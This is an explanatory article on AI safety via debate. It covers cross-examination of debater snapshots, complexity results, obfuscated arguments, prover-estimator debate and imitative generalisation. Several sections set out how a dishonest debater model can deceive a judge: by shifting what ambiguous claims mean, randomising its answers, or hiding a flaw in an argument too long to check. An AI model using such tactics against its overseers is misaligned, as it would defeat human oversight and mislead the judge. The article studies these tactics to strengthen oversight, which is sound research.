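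The first three primes are 2, 3 and 5. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the addition is valid, but the range contains only one prime, 7. Before choosing which part to attack, the honest debater asks, out of the judge's sight, what the phrase means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The dishonest debater replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then attacks the claim that there are two such primes and quotes the reply to the judge. If the reply had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

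When only one phrase is ambiguous, an ordinary question during the debate might be enough to clarify it. Cross-examination is designed for harder cases, in which the dishonest debater could wait to see which step the opponent attacks before giving a definition.

### Asking a snapshot

The rules prevent this by sending the opponent's questions to a snapshot, a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. Barnes told Filan that a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it. The opponent chooses an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it. The question and the snapshot's answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The opponent can put the same question to about ten copies, which cannot communicate with one another, and can then show the judge any one of the answers in place of an argument. The judge reads only what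 a debater quotes, so the questioning takes very little of her time.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. The snapshot has no information about which step its answer will be used to attack, so it cannot choose a reading to protect that step. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from the displacement to the spilling water. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and its displacement increases, on the grounds that the air escapes instead of sinking. If the snapshot refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion, which makes it harder for the opponent to rely on the claim later.

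Barnes first considered making debaters write down, in advance, every claim they might want to use. She told Filan that this was hopeless because nobody can prepare a list that covers every question a hostile opponent might ask. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. With snapshots, a debater in effect commits to the whole list without writing it, and the opponent can look up any item by asking. In theory, this also lets debate settle a larger class of problems, which the next section covers.

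The method works best if the honest debater can predict what the snapshot will answer. Barnes and colleagues assumed that it could, because the debaters are copies of the same model and each therefore knows everything the other knows. One commenter disagreed, arguing that two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own puzzle and learn little about the other's. A respondent suggested that the debaters could share their *activations* (the values a model computes as it works on a particular input) as well as the fixed numbers learned in training, so that both would draw on the same calculations, but acknowledged a fair amount of uncertainty about such details.

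### Random answers and honest slips

A dishonest debater might try to avoid committing itself by having each snapshot choose between two readings at random. The first snapshot can give either answer, and each of the others has a one-in-two chance of matching it, so k snapshots all agree with probability 2^(1−k). This is 50 per cent for two snapshots, about 6 per cent for five and 0.2 per cent for ten. With ten, the honest debater will almost always have a contradiction to show the judge.

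A debater that favours one reading has better odds. If each copy answers "only the ice" with probability 0.9, all ten agree about 35 per cent of the time. But this nearly commits the debater to that reading. At least one copy will almost certainly answer "only the ice", so the honest debater can plan an attack on the step that fails under that reading.

Honest debaters can also contradict themselves by accident. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a single contradiction can decide the debate. Suppose an honest snapshot misreads a question one time in 20. An opponent who asks ten copies then has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and the rules allow the opponent to quote that answer and leave out the rest. Telling the judge how all ten copies answered would be fairer. The honest debater would usually have nine or ten matching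 answers, while a debater choosing at random would have about five of each.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might produce strange or unstable behaviour, because they thought the game involved has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. A dishonest debater does best if its snapshots agree with one another but its opponent, another copy of the same model, cannot predict them. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Both players on a team must make the same move or they lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret.

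### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. The first is backtracking. If debater B answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that debater A did not expect, the debaters return to the round in which B made the statement. B confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there so A can choose a different line of attack. Once they get through a debate without backtracking, each has predicted the answers to all the questions they wanted to use, which has the same effect as the other debater committing to those answers in advance. Backtracking depends on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep backtracking and never let the debate finish.

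The second substitute uses teams of two. A's partner, A*, and B's partner, B*, leave the room while A and B debate. A and B can write notes about what they mean, which they can both read but the judge cannot. Suppose that in round 5, A asks B about a statement from round 2 and suspects that B has adapted the answer to what has happened since. A can challenge the answer, and the challenge then has three steps:

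1. B* reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers the same question.
2. A* reads the whole debate so far, the notes and both answers, without knowing which answer came from which person.
3. A* guesses which answer came from B*. If the guess is correct, team A wins the debate.

B* serves the same purpose as the snapshot. If A is attacking the claim about displacement, it helps B to say that "the iceberg" means only the ice. B* does not know about the attack and may say that it means the ice and the air. A* can then notice that one answer fits the later debate suspiciously well and guess that it came from B. If B has been consistent, the two answers should look alike and A* can only guess at random. The team had not tested this method and expected it to need some changes.

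### Objections to the team version

Several readers found problems with the team version. Even when the two answers are identical, A* guesses correctly half the time. A team with only a 20 per cent chance of persuading the judge can therefore raise its chance of winning to 50 per cent by challenging an answer it knows to be honest, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and said a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

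The same procedure also leaks context. A* can stand in for a snapshot of A only while it has not seen the later rounds, but it reads the whole debate once A makes a challenge. If B later questions one of A's own statements, A* will know which answer A now needs. A dishonest debater caught between two conflicting readings could make a challenge just to inform their partner. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might also use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

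A commenter suggested a simpler version to deal with both problems. A asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B and B* both answer it, and A wins outright if their answers differ. A* stays outside, so A's side learns nothing from the challenge, and team A no longer gets a guess that succeeds half the time. But the commenter pointed out that A could still cheat by asking a question so obscure and irrelevant that an honest B and B* might well answer it differently, such as a more sophisticated form of the question about a tree falling in the forest.

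The seriousness of this problem depends on how many questions A can ask. Suppose honest partners disagree on 5 per cent of obscure questions. A single question gives A a 5 per cent chance of an undeserved win, which is far better than 50 per cent. But if A can ask 20 unrelated questions, the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, which is worse than in the original version. The rules therefore need to limit the number of questions or attach a penalty to them. For example, if a team lost the debate whenever its challenge failed, a baseless challenge would make sense only if the team's chance of winning was already below 5 per cent.

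That penalty would also discourage some justified challenges. If B gives the convenient reading and B* chooses between two readings at random, the challenge fails half the time because their answers match. This is less of a problem with models, because an opponent can question ten snapshots, whereas a human team has only one B*.

Another commenter pointed out that B and B* could agree to answer "yes" to everything, so their answers would never differ and extra questions would not catch them. One reply was that A can also quote the answers in an argument and word the question so that "yes" helps A's case. In the iceberg debate, A could ask whether the phrase means only the ice, and then whether it means the ice and the air together. A team that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself. Another suggestion was to ask B whether an animal is a dog and B* whether it is not a dog, so that two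 yeses would conflict. This fails if the partners can tell which question is reversed, and it limits A to questions that are easy to reverse.

Yes-or-no questions also miss some kinds of trickery. In a guessing game, a player who is supposed to be thinking of one word can keep switching to another that fits all the answers so far. If A asks only whether the notes contain a word, B and B* can both say "yes" even when there isn't one. If A asks them to name the word, they can reliably agree only if B wrote it in the notes beforehand. But someone then has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer, which is one reason to have A* compare the answers.

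One reader worried that B* might predict how the debate would go and match B's answer. This reader preferred that A question B directly as soon as A suspects an ambiguity, even if A then has to abandon one line of attack and start another. A snapshot might make a similar prediction. Prediction would help it little if the opponent chose what to attack only after learning the answer, because which reading is convenient depends on that choice. It could help more if the opponent had already settled on a predictable line of attack.

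Few people outside the team had yet tried to defeat these rules. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited people who were good at physics, argumentation and deception to play the dishonest debater against trained honest debaters. Judges selected through Mechanical Turk would have five minutes for the final round. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot and, if the rules held up, to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The team already knew of one dishonest strategy that cross-examination does not stop: making an argument so long that neither debater can find its flaw.

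## Cross-examination over a computation too long to read

In the iceberg debate, a phrase had two readings, and one question settled which the debater meant. Barnes and colleagues also described a case with too many readings to list, where cross-examination still works in theory. The debaters disagree about the result of a computation with exponentially many steps, and a full description of any moment in it is too long for the judge to read.

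A toy example uses a row of seven cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. A missing neighbour at the edge counts as 0. The row starts with a single 1 in the middle, and the question is what the middle cell holds after four steps. The correct answer is 0, but the dishonest debater answers 1.

| Step | Correct row | Dishonest record |
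|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0010100 | 0010100 |
| 2 | 0100010 | 0100010 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1000101 |
| 4 | 0000000 | 0101000 |

If the judge can read whole rows, plain debate finds the error by repeatedly halving the computation. The dishonest debater states the row at step 2 correctly, so the honest debater challenges the second half. The dishonest debater then gives the wrong row for step 3, so the honest debater challenges the move from step 2 to step 3. The judge can see that the third cell should have become 1, because one of its neighbours was 1 and the other was 0.

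### Why short descriptions defeat plain debate

Now suppose the judge cannot read rows, and the debaters describe each row only by how many 1s it contains. The dishonest debater says the row at step 2 has two 1s, a description that fits 21 rows. If the honest debater challenges the first half, the dishonest debater claims to have meant 0100010, which does follow from the start. If the honest debater challenges the second half, the dishonest debater claims to have meant 0110000, which does lead to a 1 in the middle at step 4. No row does both, which is the ambiguity problem again.

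With seven cells, the honest debater could first ask about cells 2 and 6. If both are 1, the second half of the computation is wrong. Otherwise, the first half is wrong. Now suppose the computation has 2^100 steps, each row has a million cells, and the judge can read 1,000 bits. Halving would still reach a single step after 100 rounds, but there are 2^1,000,000 possible rows and only 2^1,000 possible 1,000-bit descriptions, so the average description fits 2^999,000 rows.

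Barnes and colleagues pointed out that in the opening round, the honest debater can still work out which half to challenge. Only one middle row follows from the known start and only one leads to the claimed end, so the honest debater can ask about a cell where the two differ. In later rounds, the rows at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague as well. Exponentially many readings of the middle row may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater then can't find out which half to challenge with any manageable number of questions.

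### PSPACE and NEXP

In complexity theory, PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues showed that plain debate reaches all of this class. It cannot go further, because a computer could work out who wins by trying all possible debates one after another, reusing the same memory each time. The computer needs only enough memory for one transcript, which has to be short for the judge to read it.

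NEXP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, and finding it may be harder than checking it. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* sorts oversight proposals by the problems they could settle in theory. It puts plain debate at PSPACE, debate with cross-examination at NEXP, and several forms of amplification at a class in between.

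### Asking about one cell

The argument for NEXP uses snapshots of the dishonest debater taken at the start of the game, before anyone has chosen a half to challenge. The honest debater can ask a snapshot what a particular cell held at a particular step. In the large example, 100 bits are enough to specify the step and 20 to specify the cell, so the question is short even though the record is enormous.

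Different copies may answer differently, but for each cell one answer will usually be more common than the other. The more common answers make up a complete record of the computation. Nobody writes this record down, but the honest debater is a copy of the same model and can predict every entry. The record starts correctly and ends with a wrong answer, so it must break the rule somewhere. The honest debater can therefore keep halving the disputed part of the computation, as if the whole record were written down, until only one step is left.

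The dispute in the toy example is over three entries. Cells 2 and 4 held 1 and 0 at step 2, and cell 3 held 0 at step 3. The judge applies the rule and finds that cell 3 should have been 1. The dishonest debater could avoid this contradiction only by changing an entry, for instance by saying that cell 4 held 1. But each snapshot gives the original answer for cell 4, 0, with a probability above one half. If the honest debater asks ten snapshots, the chance that none answers 0 is below one in a thousand, and a single 0 exposes the contradiction. If the snapshots were evenly split between 0 and 1, they would contradict one another.

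The same argument covers NEXP because the record can include a proof. Suppose one debater claims that a proof of some statement exists. That debater's snapshots answer questions about the proof and about each step of checking it. If no valid proof exists, any record they give must break the rule somewhere. If one exists, an honest debater can describe it correctly, and the opponent has no error to point out.

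### Witnesses in separate rooms

Computer scientists already knew of a similar jump from PSPACE to NEXP. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a verifier with one prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. In the same year, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that with several provers who cannot communicate, the verifier can settle exactly those in NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP. A single prover can adapt each answer to all the questions so far, but separate provers risk contradicting one another because they don't know what the others were asked. The snapshots in cross-examination correspond to the separate provers.

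In the classical result, nobody points out errors to the verifier, so the provers have to encode the record redundantly. The encoding spreads any mistake over much of the encoded record, so a few random questions are likely to find it. This requires the checking rule in algebraic form, which nobody has for a human judge's opinion. Debate can treat the judge as a black box, but only because the opponent finds the error.

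The judge can get by with reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which one side writes out a computation and the other points to a faulty step. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, the judge has to read at most 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate is in dispute and three to check it. The paper also calls this cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy. It assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for the computation needed to find the fault.

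### When neither debater can find the flaw

A real debater could not search a record with 2^100 rows, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second. Barnes told AXRP that unlimited debaters were "a totally unreasonable assumption", and that the hope had been that models would have clever shortcuts for solving some of these problems anyway.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can exploit this gap with an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false, but it has so many steps and so few flaws that neither can find a flaw. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge has no clear way to tell the two cases apart.

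Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, it could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge that checking the primality test is much easier than searching for factors.

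They also gave a general recipe whose results are harder to recognise. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, then argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits "A" in the same way using another uncertain statement, B, and "if A, then F" using C. Which of the four resulting steps is false depends on facts that neither debater knows.

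| A | B or C | The one false step |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| True | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |

Twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million steps, one of which is false. An honest debater who picks a branch at random each round has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the false one.

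Cross-examination does not remove this problem. It catches a debater who changes what a claim means, but every step here can have one clear meaning, and all the snapshots can give the same answer about it. The snapshots can't locate the flaw either. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation, debate can establish only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions whose proofs are short enough to write out in full and check, using some random choices. They thought people could still trust a debate if its argument was small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contained many flaws.

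### Evidence from physics debates

Barnes ran into a case like this while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

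She and Christiano later wrote that, as far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments did not look much simpler. Two of them contained about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims.

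On AXRP, Barnes was more cautious about this result. Her team had "eyeballed" some of these arguments and thought people could get good at making them with practice, but she said the team had not robustly shown this by experiment and that others should not necessarily believe it. She suspected that she could sometimes sense when an argument about mechanics was fishy, but not when one about quantum physics was. When a reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, the answer was "not systematically". The human evidence therefore consists of examples made by people who were looking for the problem, and it gives no success rate. The theoretical case is stronger, because the recipe works for any false claim as long as the debaters can find enough statements they are unsure about.

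One suggestion was to let the honest debater argue that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and such knowledge, absorbed from data, is hard to justify to the judge step by step.

### Making the prover find the error

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, whereas the original hope was to examine only a small fraction of the argument.

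Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way to keep the shorter debates. They gave the two models different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how probable each answer is.
2. The prover breaks the question down into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
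4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They continue with that subclaim in the same way until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly says whether the estimate was too high or too low, and loses if it gets this wrong. In every round but the last, the error is the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, human judgement replaces the new estimates.

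Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the numbers up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The quick test shows the estimator that the number is not prime, so exactly one interval contains a factor, but neither model can tell which. The estimator therefore gives each interval a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors. If the prover picks one and claims that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average gain of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing from a flaw it cannot find, whereas in plain debate the honest side would have had to find the false subclaim.

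The main theorem has two parts. First, if an honest prover can answer every subquestion and the argument is *stable*, the prover can guarantee itself a minimum average reward against any estimator. Second, for every prover, there is an estimator with limited extra computation that keeps the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that often answers wrongly therefore earns measurably less, even if all its arguments are obfuscated.

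### How much stability the theorem needs

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims have only a small effect on its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. If there are 12 studies, eight are favourable, and the majority disappears only if at least two of those are wrong. If two are chosen at random to be wrong, each favourable study is wrong with probability one quarter, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1 per cent risks can add up to a 10 per cent risk.

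A prover with a correct argument may therefore lose if the argument depends on many delicate steps. The estimator can assign each step a slightly low probability, and the prover may then be unable to earn the required reward. This makes debate less useful, but it does not help a dishonest prover, because the limit on a wrong prover's reward holds with or without stability.

The guarantees are demanding when one puts numbers into them. With ρ at 4 and five levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4^6, or one part in 4,096. The companion theorem guarantees that the prover will be right more than 95 per cent of the time when training reaches equilibrium only if, on all but about one question in 400,000, it has a stable argument and can answer every subquestion in it. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of about 168 billion for this level of accuracy,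 and another that rises from 1,536 with three subclaims per level to about 11 billion with ten. These are upper limits, so a trained model might need far less, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

In a July 2026 revision of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. The new definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and joined the paper as authors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in Barnes's experiments, a stronger claim than she made on AXRP.

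The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists several open problems with prover-estimator debate. One is whether researchers can make it more efficient. Another is that an honest prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. The institute also asks whether a better version could restore counterarguments and cross-examination, which the method gives up, without allowing obfuscated arguments again. One element of cross-examination remains in the last round, when a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the human judge.

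Developers might one day want to use such a theorem in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They would then have to defend the stability assumption for the questions their system faces. The theorem also assumes that people, or models imitating them, reliably reward correct answers to the small questions at the end of each debate, and developers would have to show that this is true.

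## Energy or forces, a rule that plain debate cannot justify

An expert's suspicion that an argument is obfuscated comes from experience and is hard to justify to a judge. Barnes gave Filan another example of such knowledge, in which two debaters disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One claims that breaking the problem down using conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than breaking it down into forces. It has no logical argument for this, but it has tried many problems and done better with energy. The other debater has also tried many problems, and claims that forces worked better.

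For example, suppose a bead slides from rest down a curved, frictionless wire and ends up five metres lower. Conservation of energy gives its final speed in one line, just under 10 metres per second, whatever the shape of the wire. Someone who works with forces needs the slope of the wire at every point and has many more chances to make a mistake. On a rough wire, working with forces may be more reliable, because it is easier to forget the energy lost as heat than to overlook friction when listing the forces. Both methods give the right answer when applied correctly. Which is more reliable over a whole class of problems depends on how often people or models make mistakes with each, which cannot be worked out from the laws of physics alone.

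Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning from data and generalising. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. They thought experts are justified in 90 per cent confidence far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could verify. An expert's concepts shorten her reasoning, but she may trust them only because they have worked well for her in the past.

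Filan remarked that people argue like this too. Barnes agreed, but hoped that models might do better, since debate rewards a model for explaining itself, whereas people may discard their reasoning because keeping it has never been very useful to them. That reward could help when a debater once had a chain of reasoning and lost it, but it helps less with the rule about energy, which may never have come from a chain of reasoning.

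### Halving the record

In principle, plain debate can test the rule. The debater states how well energy arguments worked on the first half of the training data and on the second half, and the opponent challenges whichever figure is wrong. They then divide the disputed half in the same way.

Suppose there are only eight training problems and energy arguments solved six of them. The debater who favours forces claims that they solved four.

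| Problems | Solved by energy arguments | Number claimed by the forces debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong, so the honest debater always has something to challenge. Here it challenges problems 5 to 8, then 7 and 8, then 7. The judge looks at one worked solution to problem 7 and sees that the energy argument gives the right answer. With a billion problems this would take 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one solution.

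The judge therefore does little of the work. The debaters have the difficult task of knowing the true count for any part of the data that comes up.

### Tallies that nobody kept

When a way of solving problems keeps working, training strengthens it in the model without keeping a separate record of the examples that strengthened it. Debaters that use their resources sensibly will have discarded the details of those examples, and Barnes thought it completely unreasonable to expect them to play the halving game well over every data point they had ever seen.

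An honest debater without tallies may be sure that the opponent's total is too low but not know which half to challenge. The opponent can claim the same about an honest total, so the judge is in the same position as with an obfuscated argument.

Developers could remedy this by keeping the tallies outside the model. For a thousand rules, each comparing two approaches on a billion problems, storing one bit per result would take 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. But developers would have to list the rules before training, and a network can rely on patterns that nobody has put into words. When a rule first comes up in a debate, somebody has to go back through the data to test it.

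### Settling the rule before the debate

In imitative generalisation, this work happens earlier, during the search for z. Here z might include the advice "if friction is negligible and the question asks for a speed, use energy; if it asks how long something takes, use forces".

The search tests this advice by having people follow it. Suppose people who follow the energy rule give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on each practice problem about speed, while people told to use forces give it 0.6. Each problem favours the energy rule by about 0.29 nats. Even if people initially thought the forces rule was about 150 times as plausible, a lead of five nats, 18 problems would be enough to reverse that lead. In Barnes's example, the rule seemed reasonable at first, which the human prior measures, and then kept working, which the human likelihood measures.

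Plain debate can deal with the first of these. Barnes said one could hold a debate about whether energy or forces is the better approach before looking at any data. She thought imitative generalisation differs mainly in being a more efficient and reasonable way to bring in the data.

Once z exists, a debate can end either at a step of reasoning that the judge checks or at something learned from data, which the debater supports by quoting z. In the debate about the bead, the honest debater quotes the advice, and the judge confirms that the passage is in z and applies to a frictionless wire. The opponent can still argue that the wire is rough, but the debaters no longer have to establish how well energy arguments worked on a billion problems. Developers fix z before the debate begins, so neither debater can rewrite it to suit its case. A debater might still exploit an ambiguous passage, which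 is a reason to question the model about what z means.

Barnes usually pictured debate as a layer on top of imitative generalisation, though she didn't think it mattered much which was the base. Debate can also help during the search. If z is very long, one debater can point out an unreasonable passage and argue that people should find the whole hypothesis less plausible.

| | Plain debate | Imitative generalisation |
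|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence comes from | Arguments made during the debate, down to a claim the judge can check | How well people predict D with the help of z, and how plausible they find z |
| What the human judges | Which debater has the better of the final dispute | The plausibility of z, and the probability of an answer if z is true |
| What developers train | Debaters that try to win, and often a model of the judge | Models that imitate both kinds of human judgement, and a final model that imitates people's answers on D′ |
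| What developers must assume | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and debaters can find the flaws | The search finds a good z, people understand it, and their priors are sound |

The two methods also collect slightly different records. The debater's intuition comes from its own attempts at the problems, while the search measures what helps people. A model might do well with forces because it can add up thousands of small pushes without error. People can't, so the search could favour energy. That would be good advice for the people making the predictions, but a poor guide to which of the model's own methods to trust. Giving people a model's help with the calculations would reduce this difference.

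### What one search costs

Barnes described imitative generalisation as a single pass over the data, instead of a new pass each time a debater appeals to past success. Whether this saves anything depends on how many hypotheses the search has to try.

Suppose there are a billion data points and a thousand disputed rules. One check is a person, or a model imitating one, trying a rule or hypothesis on one data point. If every rule needs a full pass over the data, the debates require a trillion checks. A search that scores T candidate hypotheses on all the data requires T billion. Assuming all checks take the same effort, the search takes less effort when T is below 1,000. The number of data points does not affect this comparison because both methods use all of them.

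A thousand candidates is not many. Suppose z is a thousand choices between energy and forces, one for each type of problem. Even if the choices do not affect one another, a search that starts with one version of z and reverses each choice in turn will score 1,001 candidates, one more than the break-even point. A search that also has to come up with the rules will need far more.

Repeated disputes favour the search. If each rule comes up in a thousand debates and the debaters start afresh every time, they need a million passes, and the search takes less computation for any T below a million. In practice, developers would save the result of the first dispute over each rule. But the saved results would form something like z, assembled from whichever rules debaters happened to argue about. Nobody would have judged whether the list was plausible as a whole.

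Sampling changes the totals much more. If energy arguments succeed 80 per cent of the time and force arguments 60 per cent, a random sample of a thousand problems is more than enough to show which is better.

| Method | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Debates, with all the data for each rule | 1 trillion |
| Debates, with 1,000 sampled points for each rule | 1 million |
| One search, with all the data for each candidate | T × 1 billion |
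| One search, with 1,000 sampled points for each candidate | T × 1,000 |

If both methods sample, the break-even point is again 1,000 candidates. If only the search samples, it can try up to a billion candidates before it needs as many checks as the debates. For instance, a search could score a million candidates on a thousand fresh points each, using every data point once. Neural networks are ordinarily trained in much the same way, with each small adjustment based on a small batch, so Barnes's single pass is realistic in this sense. The million-candidate search needs a thousandth as many checks as debates without sampling, but a thousand times as many as debates with sampling.

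For a common rule with a large effect, such as the one about energy, plain debate has an option that takes less work than Barnes's comparison suggests. The judge can pick problems at random, and the debaters can solve each one both ways. They don't need tallies for this, but somebody must prevent them from choosing the problems themselves.

Small samples are less useful for subtle or rare patterns. Distinguishing a 61 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one takes about 19,000 problems with each approach. If a rule concerns one problem in a million, the full data contain about a thousand relevant cases, but a random sample of a thousand points has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including any. An index could bring the relevant cases together, but only if someone already knows what to look up. A capable model's advantage over its overseers may lie largely in such patterns.

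The search would also have trouble with rare patterns if it scored every candidate on a small random batch. It can accumulate evidence over many batches, as ordinary training does, but then each reliable comparison takes more work.

### Consulting the data directly

jon crescent, a commenter on Christiano's original post, raised a related question about amplification. If amplified humans can consult a z too large for one person to read, why can't they consult D instead? The commenter's answer was that the detour pays off if z is much smaller than D. If D is a record of the planets' movements, for example, z might contain the laws of physics. The search then pays the cost of condensing D once and spreads it over all the questions that people answer later.

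Christiano added that, even with unlimited resources, people with access to D would still have to decide what to do with it. Their method would have to be at least as useful as ordinary machine learning on the same data, without introducing new alignment problems. For example, people can use a table of planetary positions to test a proposed law of motion, but finding the law is a separate task, which imitative generalisation does through its search.

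This is a stronger reason to use the method than the reduction in checks. A list of the thousand disputed rules would be convenient, and a debate can sample the data only for a rule that a debater can state.

### Safety or only efficiency

A reader of Barnes's proposal asked whether imitative generalisation makes amplification or debate safer, or only more capable. Without z, developers could still hold debates about D′ and let people and models browse D for whatever they needed. The reader could see how z might make this approach more competitive with ordinary training, but not how it would make the answers more aligned.

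Barnes replied that the distinction is not very clear, because developers can usually exchange one problem for the other. Suppose a model knows an answer only because it has learned from a large dataset. Developers who rely on debate alone lose capability if they go through the dataset again for every such question, which is very slow, or if they refuse to trust the answer, which wastes what the model knows. If they just hope that the answer is correct, they have a safety problem. She saw imitative generalisation as a way to get aligned answers to more questions in a reasonable number of steps.

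The reader also asked whether the method only speeds things up or lets amplification solve more problems with a realistic amount of computation. Barnes said it does the second. She thought debate alone could answer all the same questions only if it could include, at arbitrary points, arguments as large as the whole training set.

Her answer is convincing if developers are under pressure to use the model's uncheckable answers. A company free to ignore those answers would gain capability from z but little safety. A company whose competitors acted on them might be tempted to take them on trust, and z would give it a safer way to keep up. Sampling weakens her claim about the size of the arguments when the rules are common and easy to state, but not when they are rare and unstated.

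Using z also concentrates the risk. If a judge wrongly accepts a rule in one plain debate, the mistake may affect only that debate. A mistaken rule in z can affect every debate in which someone quotes it, because the judge accepts the rules in z. But people can examine a shared rule before anyone uses it and correct it in one place. The method makes the answers safer only if people do this well and have better reasons to trust z than to trust the debater's intuition.

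### Other ways of knowing

Imitative generalisation was a repair for a flaw in debate, so Filan asked how many more repairs researchers would have to invent. Barnes found it plausible that debate or amplification, together with imitative generalisation, would cover all the ways of knowing things. She did not expect many more gaps as large as the one left by knowledge that only intuition can justify. But she said that she might be overconfident and that there could easily be something else.

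Nobody has shown that step-by-step reasoning and learning from data are the only ways a model can come to know something. Many beliefs also combine the two. A physicist may reason carefully from a concept that she trusts from experience, and a debate about her conclusion would have to switch between checking her steps and consulting z. That is possible if z covers the concept in terms that both the debaters and the judge understand.

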